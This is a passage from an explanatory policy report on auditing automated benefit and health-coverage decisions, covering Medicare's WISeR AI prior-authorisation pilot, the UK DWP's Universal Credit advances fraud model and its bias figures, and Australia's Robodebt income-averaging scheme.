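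EFF published the first 1,000 or so pages on September 8, more than seven months after its request. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more on October 27. The releases included the vendors' agreements with CMS, the actuary's estimates and applications from 66 companies. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that members of Congress had asked for the contracts and applications several times and that CMS had declined to make them public.

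The lawsuit therefore worked better than the requests from Congress, but it was slow. The September records covered only the first three months of the pilot, so patients and doctors learned in autumn of problems that CMS had known about in spring. A lawsuit also cannot produce a measurement that nobody has made. HEALTH CARE un-covered says the records show thousands of inappropriate denials in two states, but EFF reports only the number of refusals. Somebody would have to read a sample of the files to find out how many were inappropriate.

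### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured the pilot's effect on treatment in a research letter published in JAMA on October 26, 2026. They used more than 310 million patient records from over 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. For each state and month, they counted the Original Medicare encounters that included a service on the WISeR list.

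Neprash and Barnett used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the pilot states and subtracts the change everywhere else over the same period. If monthly injections fell by 20 in the pilot states and by 5 in the others, the method would attribute a fall of 15 to the pilot. They compared the six pilot states with all the other states and the District of Columbia, using 2024 and 2025 as the period before launch and January to June 2026 as the period after.

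HealthDay reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 109.6 encounters a month relative to the other states, or 15.0% of the earlier level. The other listed services fell by 56.3 a month, or 19.5%. The earlier levels were therefore about 731 and 289 a month, and the combined fall was about 16%. If the monthly figures are averages per state, the six states together had about 6,000 fewer encounters in six months. The actual number is probably larger, because the records don't cover every hospital and clinic.

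The method assumes that, without WISeR, use would have changed equally in both groups of states. The researchers found some support for this, since use of services that did not need approval showed no significant change. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures funded the study. One author disclosed ties to Arnold Ventures and the other to the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts.

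The evidence that the pilot reduced treatment is fairly strong, but a count cannot show which treatments disappeared. Suppose a state's doctors used to give 100 injections a month, of which 15 broke Medicare's rules, and now give 85. The count would be the same whether the vendor stopped exactly those 15 or stopped 15 that patients needed and let the wasteful ones through.

Doctors may have stopped offering some of the missing treatments, so those cases never reached a reviewer. Other treatments may only have been delayed. A study that ended in June would count an injection requested in May and given in July as missing. A patient who went from Oklahoma to Kansas for treatment would lower the count in the pilot states and raise it in the comparison group, so the pilot would appear to have prevented more care than it did.

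Separate results for Ohio would help show whether delay and paperwork reduced treatment. Innovaccer, the vendor there, had planned to approve every request automatically at first. If it did, and treatment in Ohio still fell as much as elsewhere, then delay and paperwork must have caused much of the fall, because nobody was screening out waste.

### A blind second review

The most useful addition would be a second review of a random sample of decisions, by clinicians who don't know what the vendor decided. Each month the monitor would draw 32 refusals and 32 approvals from every vendor's files and mix them together. It would remove the decision and the software's output from each file, because a reviewer who knew that a file was a refusal might look for reasons to defend or condemn the decision. Two clinicians with expertise in the treatment would review each file separately, and a third would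 settle disagreements.

The vendors could keep their software as it is. In its request for applications, CMS cited a similar test as evidence for using AI. Researchers compared a model's predictions about spinal surgery with the recommendations of physicians who reviewed the same cases.

The sample has to include approvals, because otherwise a vendor could get a perfect result by approving everything. Including them also lets reviewers estimate the share of qualified patients the vendor refused. Suppose a vendor refuses 4,000 of 10,000 requests and approves 6,000, and the second review finds that 10% of the refusals and 5% of the approvals were wrong. Then the vendor refused 400 qualified patients and approved 5,700, so it refused 6.6% of the people who qualified. A vendor that refused only 1,000 requests, with the same 10% error rate, would have wrongly refused 100 patients instead of 400.

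Before anyone draws a sample, the monitor needs a review standard, which can use Medicare's existing coverage rules. Reviewers would ask whether the records that the vendor had when it decided met every requirement in the national or local rule for that treatment. One possible standard for refusals is:

| Reviewers' finding | How it counts | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| The records met the rules | Wrong refusal | The vendor approves within a day and earns nothing for the refusal |
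| The records lacked something the rules require, but the patient may qualify | Incomplete request | The vendor names the missing document, and the monitor counts the case separately |
| The records show that the patient did not qualify | Correct refusal | Nothing |
| The reviewers cannot agree on what the rule means | Disputed | CMS clarifies the rule |

The second row matters because vendors may refuse a request over poor paperwork. If a sample of 384 refusals contains 20 that were wrong on the merits and 30 for patients who qualified but whose files were incomplete, the vendor can claim an error rate of 5% by counting only the first group, and its critics can claim 13% by counting both. Only a standard that CMS adopts in advance can stop each side from choosing the number it prefers.

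Reviewers should also record whether the vendor's stated reason for a refusal matched the file. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the mid-back. Even if there was a sound reason to refuse the neck injection, he could not have known what to correct.

If reviewers find that an approval was wrong, the patient should keep it. Doctors would have reason to distrust every approval if some could later be revoked, and the monitor only needs to count the wrong ones.

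### How many files the monitor must read

Thirty-two refusals a month come to 384 a year. The figure comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion from a random sample:

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²**

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. The monitor could then conclude that the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The sample size barely depends on how many requests the vendor handles, so a vendor with 50,000 refusals needs about the same sample as one with 10,000. One month's 32 files would give a margin of about 10 points, which is too wide to judge a vendor, although the files could reveal a sudden breakdown.

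Comparing two groups of patients takes more. Suppose the monitor wants to know whether a vendor wrongly refuses disabled patients more often than others, and the true error rates are 5% for one group and 10% for the other. The usual formula is:

**n per group = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²**

With p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and their average p̄ = 0.075, the formula gives about 435 refusals in each group. The 0.842 sets the statistical power at 80%, so the monitor would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

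An ordinary random sample will contain too few people from small groups to measure their error rates precisely. If one refusal in ten concerns a patient from a rural county, a sample of 384 will include about 38 such patients, and their error rate will have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. The monitor would have to draw extra files from that group and give them less weight when calculating the vendor's overall rate. It could also combine the six vendors' files, which would require only 870 files in total for one comparison. However, the combined average might then hide a bad result at one vendor.

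Sampling 384 refusals and 384 approvals a year from each of six vendors would give 4,608 files. If two clinicians each spent half an hour on every file, the review would take 4,608 hours and cost about $920,000 at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour. CMS would pay the vendors up to $15 million a year if they prevented a tenth of the roughly $600 million of care they review, so the basic sample would cost about 6% of that amount. Getting the same precision every quarter would cost four times as much, which is harder to justify. An annual figure with monthly warnings is probably better value.

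### Why successful appeals mislead

CMS learns about some wrong refusals without additional monitoring, because doctors and patients can appeal. But this information covers only the few cases they contest.

Suppose a vendor refuses 1,000 requests, 115 of the refusals are appealed, and 92 of the appeals succeed. Assume also that an appeal succeeds exactly when the vendor was wrong. Critics can say that 80% of the refusals were wrong (92 of 115), and the vendor can say 9.2% (92 of 1,000). Neither side knows whether the 885 refusals that nobody appealed were correct. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.2%, if all of those were correct, to 97.7%, if all of them were wrong ((92 + 885) / 1,000).

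Even the lower limit of 9.2% depends on the assumption that a successful appeal means the refusal was wrong. A doctor may win an appeal by sending a document that the vendor never saw, in which case the refusal could have been correct when the vendor made it.

The number can also improve without better decisions. If the agency makes appeals harder, so that only 50 people appeal and 40 win, overturned refusals fall from 9.2% to 4% of the total even though the vendor has changed nothing. WISeR already discourages appeals because a doctor has to provide the treatment before anyone can appeal. Reviewing a random sample of 384 of the same refusals would narrow the range of uncertainty from almost 90 percentage points to about six.

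Successful appeals are still useful for finding particular faults. Ten successes over the same misread rule would tell the monitor where to look.

### Waiting times and abandoned care

A vendor can meet every deadline while a patient waits more than a week. Suppose the vendor refuses a request after three days, the doctor takes four days to resubmit it, the vendor approves it three days later, and the tracking number arrives a day and a half after that. The vendor has met the three-day limit both times, but the patient has waited eleven and a half days. Thirty-one House Democrats raised part of this problem in June, when they asked CMS how long it takes, on average, for a doctor to receive the tracking number after a vendor's decision.

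No one company is responsible for the whole wait. The regional contractor creates the number and passes it to the vendor, which sends it to the doctor. Each pair of companies signs an operating agreement, but under CMS's guide for vendors, these agreements create no legal duties. The monitor should therefore measure the wait from when the doctor first sends the request until she has both a final decision and a number she can use. It should report the wait for the tenth of patients who wait longest, as well as the median. It also has to include requests that are still open, because leaving out one that has already waited 83 days would make the average wait look shorter than it is.

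Some patients give up after a refusal, but CMS expects refusals to do some good, saying in its request for applications that they typically lead patients and doctors to discuss alternatives. The monitor can test that with Medicare claims. Six months after each refusal by a vendor, it would check whether the patient had received the treatment anywhere in the country, received a different one, gone to an emergency department or had no further care for the condition.

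Claims don't record why someone stopped seeking treatment, so the monitor would also have to phone a random sample of refused patients. It should ask approved patients the same questions, since some people change their minds about an operation whatever Medicare decides. If 20% of refused patients and 15% of approved patients go without treatment, the refusals may account for only the difference of five percentage points.

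All of these figures should be available by patient group, clinic and service. The vendors' agreements with CMS may require them to avoid illegal discrimination based on disability, and nobody can tell from a statewide average whether they comply. The wife of Michael Edgerly, the veteran who waited seven weeks for an injection, said that his pain clinic had told them the refusal rate for that service was 100%. A table of refusal rates by clinic and service would have confirmed or refuted the claim.

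### Does a clinician's signature protect patients?

A clinician must confirm every refusal, so the software cannot refuse care on its own. But this rule protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong.

Experiments give reason to doubt that clinicians will reliably catch an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model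 reduced it by about 11 percentage points. Explanations of the model's reasoning did not reliably help.

A WISeR reviewer compares a file with written rules instead of interpreting an image, and an explicit checklist may make the software's mistakes easier to see. But at Humata, the Oklahoma vendor, she sees only requests that the software did not approve, so she knows its result before she opens a file. She also works for a company that earns nothing from an approval. According to TechTarget, EFF argues that human review depends on whether the reviewer has enough time and the authority to overrule the AI.

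How often clinicians overrule the software is an ambiguous measure of whether they defer to it. On one reading of the Texas approval figures, clinicians there approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had held back, so they disagreed with it 58% of the time. That would be good evidence that they weren't simply deferring. But if doctors had to send new paperwork before those approvals, the figures would be only weak evidence about deference. A low rate would also be ambiguous, because the software might usually be right.

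The monitor could test directly whether clinicians defer to the software. For a random half of the held files, the vendor would mix in some that the software had approved and hide the software's verdict on all of them. Clinicians would review the other half as they do now. If they refused more of the held requests when they knew the verdict, and the blind second review found that the extra refusals were wrong, then knowing the verdict was causing clinicians to refuse requests wrongly. The vendor would have to change what the screen shows and how files are assigned, but not the model. The monitor should also record how long each file stays open. Two minutes on a long medical history would suggest that nobody had read it, although a file may stay open for an hour only because the clinician stepped away.

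### Keeping some cases away from the software

A blind second review finds errors but doesn't show whether people working without AI would have made fewer. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, David Engstrom and Daniel Ho (2020) propose a remedy they call prospective benchmarking. An agency sets aside a random share of its cases for people to decide without the tool and compares the results with the rest. The comparison can reveal both a faulty model and staff who defer to it too much.

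In WISeR, each vendor could choose one request in twenty at random and send it straight to a clinician who never sees the software's output. The two groups of requests should otherwise be similar, so if the software group had a higher rate of wrong refusals, the likely cause would be the software or the clinicians' trust in it. The comparison would also give CMS some of the baseline it lacks.

Comparing the vendor's reviews with and without the software would not isolate the effect of the payment formula, since the vendor would earn money from refusals in both groups. CMS could send another random share of requests to the regional contractors, which it pays according to the cost of their reviews. If the contractors also worked without the software, any difference between them and the vendor's unaided clinicians would come from the payment formula or from other differences between the organisations.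 A larger trial could separate these two causes, but each added group needs more cases. Each group would need 435 refusals to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. If 38% of requests were refused at first, as in Texas, that would take about 1,145 requests per group.

Unaided review takes more staff, and patients assigned to it may wait longer for approvals that the software would have given at once. Some will object that a lottery decided who reviewed their case. CMS could exclude urgent requests and apply the same deadline to everyone, although the vendor would then have to hire enough clinicians to meet it. The benchmark can also become less reliable, because clinicians who spend most of the week with the software may judge cases the same way without it, and those who know they are in a comparison may take unusual care.

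Benchmarking is most useful early, while the vendors still employ people who can do the work alone. CMS might run it for one year and repeat it after any major change to the software. A permanent group of 5% would detect gradual decline sooner, but the blind second review would catch much of that decline for less money and without delaying anybody.

### Access, publication and consequences

The monitor needs a complete list of requests, including those the vendor dismissed or has not answered, so it can draw its own sample. It also needs the medical records as they stood at each decision, the software's output and version number, the clinician's decision, and the time of each step. It does not need the source code to measure errors, so the usual objection about trade secrets is weak here. An engineer trying to find out why an error happened would need to see more.

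The right of access must extend to the vendors' suppliers. The public learned from the records EFF obtained that the Arizona vendor, Zyter, uses software from the data company Palantir, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*. If CMS's agreement gave an auditor access only to Zyter's own systems, Zyter could truthfully say that it did not hold some of the logs.

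CMS should not choose the monitor from companies that want WISeR contracts. Sixty-six companies applied to be vendors, and one that hoped to win a contract later would have a reason to please CMS or discredit a rival. The health department's inspector general could appoint the monitor instead and receive its reports directly.

CMS already accepts outside checks elsewhere in Medicare. *Medicare Part C and Part D Data Validation* requires private Medicare plans to have certain data they report to CMS independently audited every year. When CMS's own audits of those plans find failures that need correction, the plan must submit a corrective action plan within 30 days of the final report, and CMS then reviews it and validates the correction. CMS also publishes a report on its own audits. WISeR vendors make decisions about individual patients, so there seems to be little reason to scrutinize them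 less than a private plan's data.

The monitor should publish its results every quarter for each vendor and service, with the number of files each percentage is based on. It should combine groups so small that readers could identify a patient. It should send the results to CMS and the vendor first so that they can correct factual mistakes, but neither should be able to delay publication beyond a fixed date.

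Publication alone may change little, so CMS should also commit in advance to acting at certain thresholds. Suppose it will tolerate a wrong-refusal rate of up to 10%. If it acted whenever a sample of 384 showed more than 10%, it would penalise a vendor whose true rate was exactly 10% almost half the time, by chance. If it waited for 50 wrong refusals, or 13%, that vendor would trigger action only about 3% of the time. A vendor with a true rate of 15% would trigger it about 88% of the time, but one at 12% would avoid action in about seven years out of ten. CMS could use two thresholds. Above 10%, the monitor would draw a larger sample. At 13%, a second clinician from outside the vendor would have to confirm every refusal until the rate fell.

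Delays need a threshold as well. CMS might require a vendor to automatically approve any request left unanswered for ten days. Some wasteful treatment would get through, but the vendor would no longer save money by understaffing its reviews.

CMS has most of the powers it would need. In its description of the payment method, CMS says it may later adjust payments for additional performance measures. Adding the monitor's error rate to the quality score would have little effect while the largest cut is 10%. CMS could instead withhold payment for the estimated share of refusals that were wrong. A vendor with 1,000 paid refusals and an error rate of 13% would lose payment for 130 of them, whether or not any doctor had complained. CMS would credit the vendor for any of those it had already refused to pay for. The vendor would then gain much less from careless refusals, though it would still earn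 nothing from a correct approval.

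## The national auditor and the benefit-fraud model in Britain

CMS would have to appoint an independent monitor for WISeR, but British benefits already have an auditor independent of ministers, the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament. In July 2022 it confirmed that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, was using machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments. Public Law Project, a legal charity, said in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that it believed this was the first official confirmation. Over the next three years the auditor, a committee of MPs and campaigners pressed DWP to show how the model treated different groups.

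### From request to decision

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes or no work. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) describes the wait as a major cause of debt and food bank use. To get through it, claimants can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance of up to their estimated first payment, which DWP then deducts from later payments. In 2024-25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

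Fraudsters can exploit a system that pays before finishing its checks. In 2020 the auditor reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. Before the pandemic a caseworker had to meet every applicant in person, and DWP noticed a spike in fraud when these meetings stopped.

The model estimates the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. It learned from past requests that fraud investigators had labelled as fraudulent or genuine. If it rates a new request as high-risk, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, this employee doesn't see the risk score or know that the model flagged the case. DWP also sends these employees some requests that the model rated as low-risk. A claimant who is refused can ask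 again, and the main Universal Credit claim continues separately.

### How the figures became public

DWP was reluctant to publish anything about the model's performance. In a June 2023 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister declined to release the model's trial results because fraudsters could use the information.

A month later, the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) recommended that DWP regularly publish summaries of its assessment of bias in machine-learning models and of any effect on customer service. The auditor wanted DWP to commit to this in a reply it was already due to send to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine how departments spend money.

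Neil Couling, the DWP director general for fraud, told the committee that analysts outside the team running the model would oversee the fairness analyses. He also promised results in the next annual accounts, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The committee still concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. It wanted an annual report on how data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and people with characteristics protected by equality law.

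The next accounts appeared on 22 July 2024 without the results. DWP said only that its analysis raised no immediate concerns. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticises this as weak compliance with the committee's request. Lim's *AI was meant to make the DWP benefits system more efficient* dates the analysis to February, so DWP had had the figures for about five months by then.

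Public Law Project obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information rules in late 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP itself published a fuller assessment on 17 July 2025, two years after the auditor's recommendation. As with WISeR, a freedom of information request produced the first figures, but pressure from Parliament probably helped produce the second set.

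### What DWP measured

DWP's 2025 assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, covers requests that the model scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If someone had made more than one request, analysts picked one at random. For each group, they calculated the share of requests that the model flagged as high-risk and the share of flagged requests that staff refused. DWP treats a refusal as proof that the flag was correct.

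They then compared each group with the largest one of its kind:

**Relative likelihood = rate in the group ÷ rate in the comparison group**

A result of 1 means the two rates are equal. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25. The table gives DWP's results. An added column multiplies the two ratios to show how many requests the model flagged and staff then refused, relative to the comparison group.

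| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 | Inconsistent |
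| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Consistent |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying than the one for people aged 66 or over, although the older group's figure looks the worst. People aged 66 or over made only 0.1% of the requests and qualify for Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. For the same number of requests, the model flagged 2.8 times as many from people aged 55 to 65 as from the comparison group, but its flags were right little more than half as often. DWP admitted that the model was working less well than it expected for some age groups.

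DWP accepts a disparity if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, reasoning that the model may fairly flag a group more often if those flags also prove correct more often. But this test does not account for the size of the ratios. From equal numbers of requests, the model flagged 83 people in couples for every 100 single claimants, but staff refused only 20 couples for every 100 single claimants they refused. Flags on couples therefore proved correct only 0.24 times as often as flags on single claimants, yet DWP called the result "good" because both ratios were below 1. A single cut-off score can produce some difference of this kind, for instance if flagged single claimants tend to have much higher scores, but a ratio of 0.24 deserves an explanation.

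The model's flags were about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which would satisfy one common standard of fairness. But for the same number of requests from each group, the model held up more than twice as many non-UK nationals whom staff later approved, so honest non-UK nationals still bear more of the burden. As in the COMPAS dispute, whether the model counts as fair depends on which test the institution chose.

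In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its own inquiry. The IMA explains in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was assured by classified information that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality if it relies on other details that differ between foreigners and British citizens. The IMA also took assurance from DWP's own fairness assessment and transparency record, and from the auditor's work.

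### Missing information about claimants

British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP tested only age, which it calculated from dates of birth. It could not test race, sex, disability, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy, gender reassignment or marriage. Equality questions are optional for Universal Credit applicants. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give an answer other than "prefer not to say", and too few of the people flagged by the model did so.

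DWP warned that the other groups it compared are not substitutes for groups with protected characteristics. For example, a person may report an illness that is not legally a disability, and a couple who claim together may not be married. DWP also could not look at combinations of protected characteristics, such as age and race.

A threshold makes sense because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, 600 of them state their ethnicity, and 150 of those belong to ethnic minorities. The true number could be anywhere from 150 to 550, depending on the other 400. If 700 people answered and the same proportion belonged to minorities, the range would be 175 to 475. Passing DWP's threshold narrows the range by only a quarter, and the answers still have some value when the response rate falls just short of it.

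Some of the claimants who did not answer may be fraudsters, who have little reason to describe themselves truthfully. A fairness test should protect the flagged claimants whom staff approved. DWP could calculate their response rate separately. It could also phone a random sample of a few hundred of them, explain that their answers will not affect their claims, and ask the questions again.

The gap also limits what DWP can achieve through its main promised remedy, retraining the model. Retraining might reduce the disparity for older claimants but increase one for an ethnic minority, and DWP would not find out.

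### How much fraud the model finds

DWP decided there were "minimal concerns" and that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate. It argued that it had to act on fraud and that checking every claimant's evidence would be slow. It also reported that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a control group.

The control group combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP presumably took the same percentage from each category, or adjusted the results, so that the group represented all requests. It cannot have used half of each without adjustment, because the ratio could then never exceed two. For example, if staff refused 30% of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, they would refuse 15% of the control group, which is half the high-risk rate.

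If so, the model misses most of the fraud that staff could detect. DWP withholds the number of requests it flags, but the ratio of 49.24 limits how large that number can be. Even if the model flagged every claimant aged 66 or over, it flagged at most one in 49 of those aged 35 to 44, or about 2%. For people aged 55 to 65, the limit is 2.8 times as high, at 5.7%. Since the group aged 35 to 44 is the largest, the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests, and reaching even that figure would require an implausible age distribution. If 4% of requests were flagged and these were 2.9 times as likely as average to be fraudulent, they would contain about 12% of the fraud (0.04 × 2.9 = 0.116). The model therefore misses at least 88%, although DWP's other controls may catch some of it.

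The savings have been small as well. DWP's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, told the committee in a December 2025 letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP has not disclosed what the model cost, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

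DWP says the model contributed to more than halving advances fraud. The model's savings of at most £1.7 million a year cannot explain much of a fall of tens of millions, unless it also deterred many fraudsters from applying. Schofield credited the larger, indirect effect to all of DWP's controls together. The fraud estimates are also very uncertain. DWP put fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25, and the two ranges overlap.

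Schofield explained that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. But its control group already contains randomly selected requests that staff have checked, including some that the model did not flag. DWP could use this group to estimate how much fraud the model misses, and to check whether the groups it flags more often commit more fraud. Flagged requests alone cannot show that, because DWP would not know how many of the other requests were fraudulent. For small groups, DWP would need several years of data or a larger sample.

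DWP's remaining argument about the burden on claimants is that the delay is short. Flagged requests that staff approved had a median delay of one day, while DWP paid requests the same day if no fraud control had flagged them. But the median could still be one day if one in ten approved claimants waited a week, and a week without money is serious for someone who has asked for an advance to buy food.

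Most people whose requests the model delays are probably honest. The top of DWP's range for fraud and error, £60 million, is 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances. If fraudulent requests are of average size and other controls stop relatively few of them, no more than about 22% of flagged requests are fraudulent (2.9 × 7.5%).

### The caseworker as a safeguard

DWP calls the human decision its "ultimate safeguard". It hides the model's role from its staff, so they have less opportunity to defer to the software than Humata's clinicians do.

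Whether this works depends on the mix of high-risk and other cases that employees receive. If 95 out of 100 came from the model's high-risk list, an employee would soon learn to suspect all of them. DWP has not published the actual proportion.

A more serious weakness is that DWP also uses the employee's decision to judge whether the model was right. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from each of two groups, and 20 in each are fraudulent. Staff refuse all the fraudulent requests, but in one group they also refuse ten honest people who cannot find their documents in time. DWP would count 30 correct flags in that group and 20 in the other, so the staff's mistakes would make the model look 1.5 times as accurate for the group they treated worse.

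DWP also trained the model on earlier investigators' decisions. Its data protection assessment acknowledged that this historical data might contain biases and mistakes, and its data protection team advised continuous testing. If DWP retrains the model on recent refusals, mistakes in those refusals could affect what the model flags later. A blind second review, like the one proposed for WISeR, could catch those mistakes before retraining.

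Claimants can challenge a refusal, and DWP says the ordinary appeal process applies. But an appeal that takes more than five weeks is of little use, because the first regular payment should arrive before the appeal ends.

### What the auditor could compel

The head of the National Audit Office has a legal duty to obtain enough evidence to judge whether DWP spent public money as Parliament intended. If it did not, he can qualify his opinion on the accounts, a formal public warning that something is wrong with them. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), published on 9 July, he did so for the 38th year in a row because of fraud and error in benefit payments.

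The national auditor can recommend that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publish a bias analysis, but he cannot make it retrain or switch off its benefit-fraud model. The Public Accounts Committee can question officials in public and demand explanations, which makes a recommendation harder to ignore. DWP still took two years to publish a full assessment.

The auditor's formal warning may encourage DWP to use more fraud models, because the warning concerns payments that break the rules. In 2025-26 DWP overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion in benefits other than the State Pension. Refusing an advance to an honest claimant would barely affect the accounts, since the claimant should receive the money later as ordinary benefit. The Public Accounts Committee also pushed in this direction in *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23*, calling the level of fraud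 and error "unacceptably high", although it also wanted more evidence about bias.

The auditor did not mention the model in his 2026 report. He was considering whether to tolerate more than his usual 1% of fraud and error before qualifying the accounts, because he doubted that DWP could get below that level without redesigning benefits or paying for much more intensive checks. A higher limit might relieve some of the pressure on DWP to automate, but it would not oblige DWP to test for bias. The committee was still corresponding with DWP about the model, and on 3 September it published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

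### Machine learning for other kinds of fraud

DWP began developing other models before it had answers about fairness. Schofield told the committee that it was working on models for undeclared partners, self-employment and savings, The Stack reported. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* later reported four models in development and testing. Campaigners obtained internal documents on several pilots and found disparities in those pilots too, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*.

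After publishing the 2025 assessment, DWP told Parliament that the advances model was the only one "deployed at scale in live service", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. By its own account, then, DWP had not extended machine learning to other kinds of fraud on a large scale, though its wording does not rule out smaller trials that affect real claimants.

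Neither the auditor nor the committee could make DWP resolve the disparities before it introduced another model. DWP could set that condition itself, for instance by not using a model until it had enough data to test for disparities by race and disability among the people the model flags. The condition would delay some savings, and DWP overpaid an estimated £6.7 billion in Universal Credit in 2025-26. But a model that checks existing claims could interrupt someone's regular income, which would usually do more harm than delaying an advance by a day.

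## Robodebt: corrections that left the calculation unchanged

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, calculated how much people supposedly owed and billed them, whereas DWP's model in Britain picks out requests for an official to review. The Department of Human Services, which paid Australian benefits, ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. It improved its letters, website and telephone help during those years but kept the calculation that produced false debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation, put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people.

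### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually holds only an annual figure from each employer. Human Services compared the tax figures with the income people had reported while on benefit, and asked them to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or gave only some of the details, the computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment. It did the same if someone only confirmed the annual total, which was easy to do because it was often correct.

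Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$20,800 in all. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no income. But her employer has told the tax office that she worked there all year. Averaging A$20,800 over 26 fortnights gives her an income of A$800 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.

The table shows the resulting debt for a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

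| | Her actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | A$0 | A$350 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,550 |

The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the bill to A$5,005.

If the employer had given the right dates, averaging would have put all the income in the first 13 fortnights and created no debt. But employers sometimes gave the wrong dates. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the case of a woman it calls Ms H. Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. A debt collector demanded A$5,874.53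 from her before staff reassessed the case and cancelled the debt. Human Services already had the correct leaving date on file, having confirmed it with the employer six years earlier.

Correct dates do not help people with irregular work. If the imaginary woman had worked every second fortnight all year and claimed benefits only in the other fortnights, averaging would have produced the same A$4,550. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who said he had claimed only when he was not working. His debt fell from A$3,777.43 to zero.

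Averaging can also understate a debt. If the woman had earned the whole A$20,800 during her 13 fortnights on benefit without declaring it, she would have been entitled to nothing and would owe A$6,500, but averaging would produce a bill for only A$4,550. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight.

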